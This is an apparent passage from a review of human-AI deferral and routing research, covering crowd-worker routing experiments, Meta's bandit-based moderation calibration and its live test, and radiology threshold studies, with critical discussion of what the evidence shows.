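To score a policy, researchers need to know the result of every possible action. Gao and colleagues therefore started from fully labelled datasets and hid every result except that of the logged action. They assigned a reward of 1 to a correct label and 0 to a wrong one. Because they constructed their records this way, their tests provide little evidence about whether real records satisfy the assumption.

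In one test, five crowd workers had labelled segments of biomedical text, with accuracies of 82%, 93%, 89%, 90% and 64%. The table shows total reward on about 300 test segments. The last column is calculated from the best worker's overall accuracy.

| Cost per consultation | Random worker | Model alone | Routing to a random worker or the model | Routing that also picks the worker | Always the best worker |
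|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 231 | 250 | 270 | 279 |
| 0.05 | 235 | 231 | 238 | 257 | 264 |
| 0.1 | 220 | 231 | 240 | 245 | 249 |
| 0.3 | 160 | 231 | 230 | 230 | 189 |

Routing that picks the worker beat the other tested methods at low costs, but asking the best worker every time would have done slightly better. Much of the routing's gain probably came from avoiding the weakest worker, whom it never chose. A test on images labelled by 18 people gives better evidence of complementary strengths. Routing scored 79.2 there, against 66.5 for the model and 53.8 for the humans after costs. With a larger network as the model, routing's lead over the model alone fell from 12.7 to 8.7.

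*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to actions that experts never take in some kinds of cases. Reweighting can't estimate the results of such actions, so the extension assumes that they would have failed. This seems reasonable for the CIFAR-10H photographs. Where people's choice was more than 99% predictable, it was right 99.95% of the time, and the assumption raised the system's accuracy from 92.6% to 94.0%. But the assumption also makes the expert's answer the label again in those cases, so the system will copy any mistake that experts make consistently.

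The same paper includes a small test of updating. The system sends unfamiliar cases to humans, and the team tuned its definition of "unfamiliar" on 150 cases from after a simulated shift. On the biomedical text, with the smallest training set, tuning raised the system's score from 327 to 425. This matched the score for humans alone, because the tuned system sent them every case. The 150 cases were enough to show that the model should stop answering, but the update didn't find a useful way to divide cases between the model and humans. It did find one on synthetic data with a large shift, where the score rose from 2,654 to 2,978 and humans alone scored 1,821.

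Both papers use data from a period when humans decided every case. Gao and colleagues leave to future work learning from a deferral system's own records, where humans decided only some cases. But an operator who wants to update a deployed rule will usually have this kind of data.

### Content moderation at Meta

Lykouris and Weng describe current content moderation practice as a rule with two fixed thresholds. The platform removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up those below the lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. They base this on two papers about Meta. One describes a simulator of Meta's review queues, in which an available reviewer gets the waiting post with the highest value, based on severity, expected views and review time. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) notes that operators still need practical guidance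 on where to set the two thresholds.

Meta's system is "fixed" only loosely, because the scores themselves change. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how. Meta has many risk models, each for a particular kind of violation, and their scores aren't comparable. For each model and band of scores, the system estimates a factor that converts the score into the severity reviewers have found. It adds a margin for uncertainty, which encourages exploration, and gives the post the highest converted score. Suppose a hate-speech model scores a post at 0.8 with a factor of 0.5, and a nudity model scores it at 0.6 with a factor of 1.2. Without the margins, the converted scores are 0.40 and 0.72, so the post's estimated severity is 0.72.

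The system updates these factors every five minutes and gives older reviews less weight. With a discount of 1% per hour, for example, a day-old review would count for 79% of a new one, and a week-old review for 18%. Meta can also add a new risk model quickly. After racist comments about Black footballers used particular emojis, the company added a model to detect those emojis in discussions of football. The bandit uses reviews to estimate how reliable such a model is, and reduces its influence when the trend passes.

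The bandit decides which posts reviewers see, while a separate step removes unambiguous violations automatically. Unlike a full deferral rule, the bandit doesn't compare the reviewer's accuracy with the model's. It also treats the reviewer's verdict as the true severity, so it can't detect when reviewers get worse.

Avadhanula and colleagues first tested the system offline, in a simulator based on the latest 30 days of data. They used the simulator to choose the exploration method and the discount, and it predicted significant gains in integrity value, which multiplies a post's severity by its expected future views plus a constant. If the data contained severities only for posts that reviewers had seen, the simulator also had a selective labels problem.

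The live test ran from 9 to 20 August 2021 in many languages and regions. Reviewers handled 963,908 jobs under the bandit and 1,184,526 under the existing system. For the same reviewer capacity, the bandit raised integrity value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%). The team estimated that the existing system would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match it. That is only about an hour a week for each of Meta's roughly 15,000 reviewers, which seems too little for a 13% gain, since extra hours normally go to less valuable posts. The estimate may therefore cover only part of Meta's review work.

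This is good evidence that the new system was better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of updating. The old system used one general model, which Meta retrained periodically. The bandit used many specialised models, explored more, and recalibrated every five minutes, and any of these differences could have produced the gain. To measure updating alone, Meta would have needed a third group of posts, ranked with the bandit's factors frozen as they stood on 9 August. The share of loss that updating recovered is unknown, because the frozen copy might have done almost as well over the 12 days or fallen behind quickly.

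### Few live tests elsewhere

Radiology studies mostly calculate what a threshold would have done. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* applied two cut-offs to 99,489 Norwegian screening examinations. If the model alone had cleared the examinations it scored from 1 to 5, radiologists would have had 55.4% fewer to read, and the model would have cleared 15 of 688 screen-detected cancers. With a cut-off of 7, the figures are 70.8% and 21 cancers. The comparison favours the radiologists because it includes only cancers that the screening programme found, and so leaves out any that radiologists missed and the model might have caught.

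*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* warns that recalling every woman with the top score of 10 would raise the recall rate to around 10%, two to four times the normal rate. Kelly and colleagues reset their model's threshold using live data, but the model did not influence care, and no parallel group used the old threshold.

Other recent work evaluates whole systems without isolating the effect of an update. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) found in simulations that moderation that adjusts to feedback helped a platform recover from a sudden shock substantially better than the alternatives. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates whether a particular combination of business AI agent and human reviewers is fit for use. It counts the result of human review as part of the system's reliability instead of treating an escalated case as solved.

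Published live tests of updated routing appear to be very rare. Among these accounts, only Avadhanula and colleagues report one, and none compares an updated rule in live use with a frozen copy of the same rule. Companies may have run such tests in fraud review or customer support without publishing them. The fraud studies discussed earlier used synthetic experts or simulated payments.

The way companies release software may be one reason. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026), about a production search-ranking system, reports that each online test bundles many changes, so the team can't attribute a live gain to any one of them and relies on offline tests to assess individual changes. Deferral adds another problem if the updated and frozen groups share reviewers. An updated rule that defers more cases lengthens the queue for both groups, which harms the frozen group and makes the update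 look better than it is. A fair test would have to reserve reviewers for each group.
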